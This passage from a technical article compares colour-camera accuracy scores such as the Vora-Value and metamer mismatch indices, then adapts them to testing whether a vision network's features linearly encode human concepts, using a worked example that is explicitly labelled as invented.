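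DXOMARK leaves the index out of its overall ratings because it barely separates the better cameras. The index also changes with the lamp. DXOMARK states that only a camera that meets the Luther condition can score 100, but the test uses only 18 patches under one lamp, so a camera that fails the condition could still score 100. The restricted lights for camera B have the same limitation.

*Sensitivity metamerism index digital still camera* compared several candidate indices on 13 sets of sensitivities. The index that best tracked potential colour errors was modelled on an existing one for rating lamps.

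### How large could the error be?

We can't find the largest possible error from an average over samples. Suppose camera B records (3, 1). The first two entries of the light must add up to 3, and the third must be 1. Since the second entry can be anything from 0 to 3, the eye's second response can be anything from 1 to 4. The safest guess is 2.5, which could still be wrong by as much as 1.5.

*Comparing Colour Camera Sensors Using Metamer Mismatch Indices* (Hull and Funt, 2015) applies this idea to real cameras. The method starts with a light that has equal power at every wavelength and finds thousands of other lights that give the camera the same readings. The eye's responses to these lights fill a region of colour space called the metamer mismatch volume. The index is the ratio of this region's size to the size of the region enclosed by the eye's responses to single-wavelength lights. Changing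 the brightness or applying an invertible linear map does not alter the ratio.

Hull and Funt then repeat the calculation in reverse, with lights that match for the eye but may differ for the camera, and average the two results. Roshan and Funt also proposed an index based on metamer mismatch.

The lights that produce the largest errors have power at only three wavelengths. Such lights are rare outside laser displays, so Hull and Funt used mixtures of three bell-shaped spectra instead. They tried two widths, with standard deviations of 25 and 50 nanometres, and found 10,000 matching lights for each camera. The two widths gave similar results for most cameras, but one camera did relatively worse with the narrower spectra.

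This approach directly measures what the Luther condition is meant to rule out. But averaging the two directions combines errors that no correction can fix with differences that a correction may be able to ignore. Volume can also be misleading, because a region measuring 10 by 0.1 by 0.1 has the same volume as a cube with sides of about 0.46 but allows a far larger error. Hull and Funt mention the region's diameter as an alternative.

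A calculated limit may also be too low. *Metamer Mismatching* (Logvinenko, Funt and Godau) introduced an algorithm that places no restrictions on the possible surfaces, because earlier methods gave only approximate answers. *Metamer mismatch volumes using spherical sampling* (Mackiewicz, Rivertz and Finlayson, 2017) later found that a method based on assumptions about the shape of the extreme spectra could considerably underestimate the largest mismatch.

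### Different scores, different winners

Finlayson and Zhu calculated several scores for the Canon 5D Mark II with and without a filter designed to raise its Vora-Value. The colour errors cover 1,995 surfaces under 102 lamps, so they differ from the earlier figures for daylight alone.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vora-Value | 0.934 | 0.995 |
| Mean colour error | 1.42 | 0.30 |
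| Median | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 99th percentile | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 29.4 | 10.1 |

Every score improves, but by different amounts. The gap between the Vora-Value and 1 shrinks by 93%, the mean error by 79% and the maximum error by 66%. Even at a Vora-Value of 0.995, the worst colour is still wrong by about ten times the smallest difference a person notices.

Which design is best can also depend on the score used. Zhu and Finlayson compared three filters for a Canon 40D, each required to let through at least 20% of the light at every wavelength.

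| Filter designed for | Vora-Value | Mean colour error | Maximum colour error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Luther condition | 0.981 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Measured surfaces and lamps | 0.982 | 0.45 | 10.6 |
| The Vora-Value | 0.986 | 0.51 | 12.1 |

Each filter is best on one score. The filter with the highest Vora-Value also has the largest maximum error. The filter with the lowest mean error had an advantage because its designers used the same spectra as the test.

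The same thing happens when researchers rank whole cameras. Hull and Funt report that Jiang and others ranked 28 cameras by fit error and by mean colour difference, and the two rankings had little in common. Hull and Funt's index generally followed the fit error, but some cameras had a small fit error and a large possible mismatch. Anyone who chooses a score after seeing the results can therefore influence which camera ranks first.

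### Scores for networks

Each colour score has a counterpart for networks, with the stimulus set in place of the wavelengths.

| Colour score | Network counterpart |
|---|---|
| Error of the best linear fit | Total squared error of the probes |
| q factor | Share of one feature's variance that the concept scores predict |
| Vora-Value | Average share of variance predicted, after making the concept scores uncorrelated and equal in variance |
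| τ | Forward fit for the worst concept |
| Mean colour difference | Average probe error in units that people can notice |
| Metamer mismatch | Largest difference in human scores between inputs with the same features |

ISO's 2021 report describes a colour score by Sharma that is already very close to the forward fit. Let K be the average of rrᵀ over a set of surface reflectances r. In its simplified form, the score is

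trace(XᵀKQ(QᵀKQ)⁻¹QᵀKX) / trace(XᵀKX)

The score is the fraction of the average total squared human response to those surfaces that the best linear correction predicts. A forward fit pooled over several concepts uses the same calculation after subtracting the averages. ISO reports that this score tracks the mean colour difference well. A drawback of pooling is that a concept with little variance hardly affects the total.

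**A report should give the worst concept's score.** Each concept needs its own forward fit, but even separate fits can overstate the match when concepts are correlated. Suppose size and danger have a correlation of 0.8, and a network represents size perfectly but nothing else about danger. A probe for danger then has a forward fit of 0.64, all of it due to size. If size and danger have the same variance, the combination danger − 0.8 × size is uncorrelated with size, and its forward fit is 0. Similarly, camera B fits one curve in the eye's span worse than it fits either e1 or e2.

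With many concepts, the lowest score will be low partly by chance, so the researcher should check it on new inputs.

Errors should be measured in units that mean something to people, because a forward fit of 0.9 doesn't show whether anyone would notice the errors. A possible counterpart of the colour unit is the difference in score at which 75% of people agree which of two animals is, say, more dangerous. If we call this difference one step, an error of a tenth of a step is negligible, while an error of three steps would reverse judgements that nearly everyone agrees on.

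The noise ceiling is needed too. If y is the average rating from k people, and individual ratings of the same photograph vary independently around their long-run average with variance s², the highest possible forward fit is about

1 − s² / (k × variance of y)

With ten raters, s² = 2.25 and a variance of 4, the ceiling is 0.94. A probe with a forward fit of 0.90 would have little room to improve.

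An imperfect match can be scored by its largest possible error. If two inputs have the same features but human scores of 2 and 8, any function of the features must be wrong by at least 3 on one of them. Hull and Funt approximated the full range of such mismatches for cameras, but nobody can calculate it for a network, so a search gives only a lower bound on the largest error. The researcher also has to decide which inputs count, as Hull and Funt had to decide how narrow a light's spectrum could be.

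**The score should stay the same under any invertible linear map of the features.** Ordinary least squares meets this requirement, but ridge regression doesn't, because it penalizes large weights. One solution is to replace the features with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance before applying the penalty. Any invertible mixture of the original features then gives the same result. But this can magnify directions that contain only noise. Researchers may therefore need to drop the directions that had the least variance, and the result then depends somewhat on the cutoff they choose.

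Calculating the reverse fit both before and after equalising the variances would show how much it depends on the scale of the features.

### A full test

A researcher could combine these measures as follows:

1. Choose the network, the layer, the concepts and the stimulus set. Specify who will rate the inputs, and whether the claim covers altered or generated images.
2. State the tolerance for each concept before looking at any results.
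3. Collect the ratings, then estimate the noise ceiling and the size of one step.
4. Fit the probes on one part of the stimulus set and test them on another. Keep all the photographs of one species or object in the same part, and choose the penalty using only the fitting part.
5. Repeat the fit with random weights in the same network, and with the raw inputs if possible.
6. Report the forward fit for every concept and the worst combination, and the reverse fit with its ceiling.
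7. Search for inputs that have nearly the same features, and ask people to rate them.
8. Give a separate verdict for each concept.

The second step matters because a small change in the tolerance can reverse the result. If we require 99% of colours to have an error below 3, the Canon 5D Mark II passes with its filter and fails without it. If we require every colour to have an error below 3, it fails with or without the filter.

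The right tolerance depends on the use, and should be strict for a program that warns hikers about dangerous animals.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a 768-feature layer of a vision network is linear in three concepts: an animal's size, furriness and danger. Ten people rate each of 2,000 photographs, covering 400 species, from 0 to 10 on each concept. The researcher fits the probes on 300 species and tests them on the other 100.

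Before starting, the researcher sets four requirements for each concept:

- The forward fit must reach 90% of the noise ceiling.
- It must be at least 0.2 higher than with random weights.
- The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) must be no more than one step.
- In a search that produces 100 pairs of natural-looking images with nearly the same features, people's ratings may differ by more than two steps in at most five pairs.

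The reverse fit has no pass mark because the claim concerns only the weak form of the criterion.

| Invented results | Size | Furriness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Forward fit, trained network | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 95% | 93% | 70% |
| Forward fit, random weights | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Typical error, in rating points | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
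| One step, in rating points | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical error, in steps | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| Pairs that differ by more than two steps | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The average forward fit is 0.83. Reporting only this figure would hide that the concept of danger fails three of the four requirements. Danger does pass the comparison with random weights, so training has improved the features for this concept, but not enough.

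Some of the 0.66 for danger comes from the other concepts, because large, furry animals such as bears tend to be dangerous. Size and furriness together predict 45% of the variance in the danger ratings. For the part of danger that they don't predict, the forward fit is only 0.44.

The reverse fit is 0.06, compared with a ceiling of 0.31 for three concepts and a score of 0.02 with random weights. That would rule out the strong form, which the researcher hasn't claimed.

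In the worst pair the search found for danger, one picture shows a dog snarling and the other a similar dog yawning. People rate them 8.1 and 1.9 for danger, but the layer gives them nearly the same features. If the features were identical, any correction would be wrong by at least 3.1 points on one of the dogs.

To test whether a more flexible map would help, the researcher fits a non-linear probe for danger. Its forward fit is 0.70, still far below the ceiling. Together with the evidence from the two dogs, this suggests that the layer has lost much of the missing information rather than encoding it non-linearly. An earlier layer may still separate a snarl from a yawn. If the researcher searches for that layer, the final test will need new photographs.
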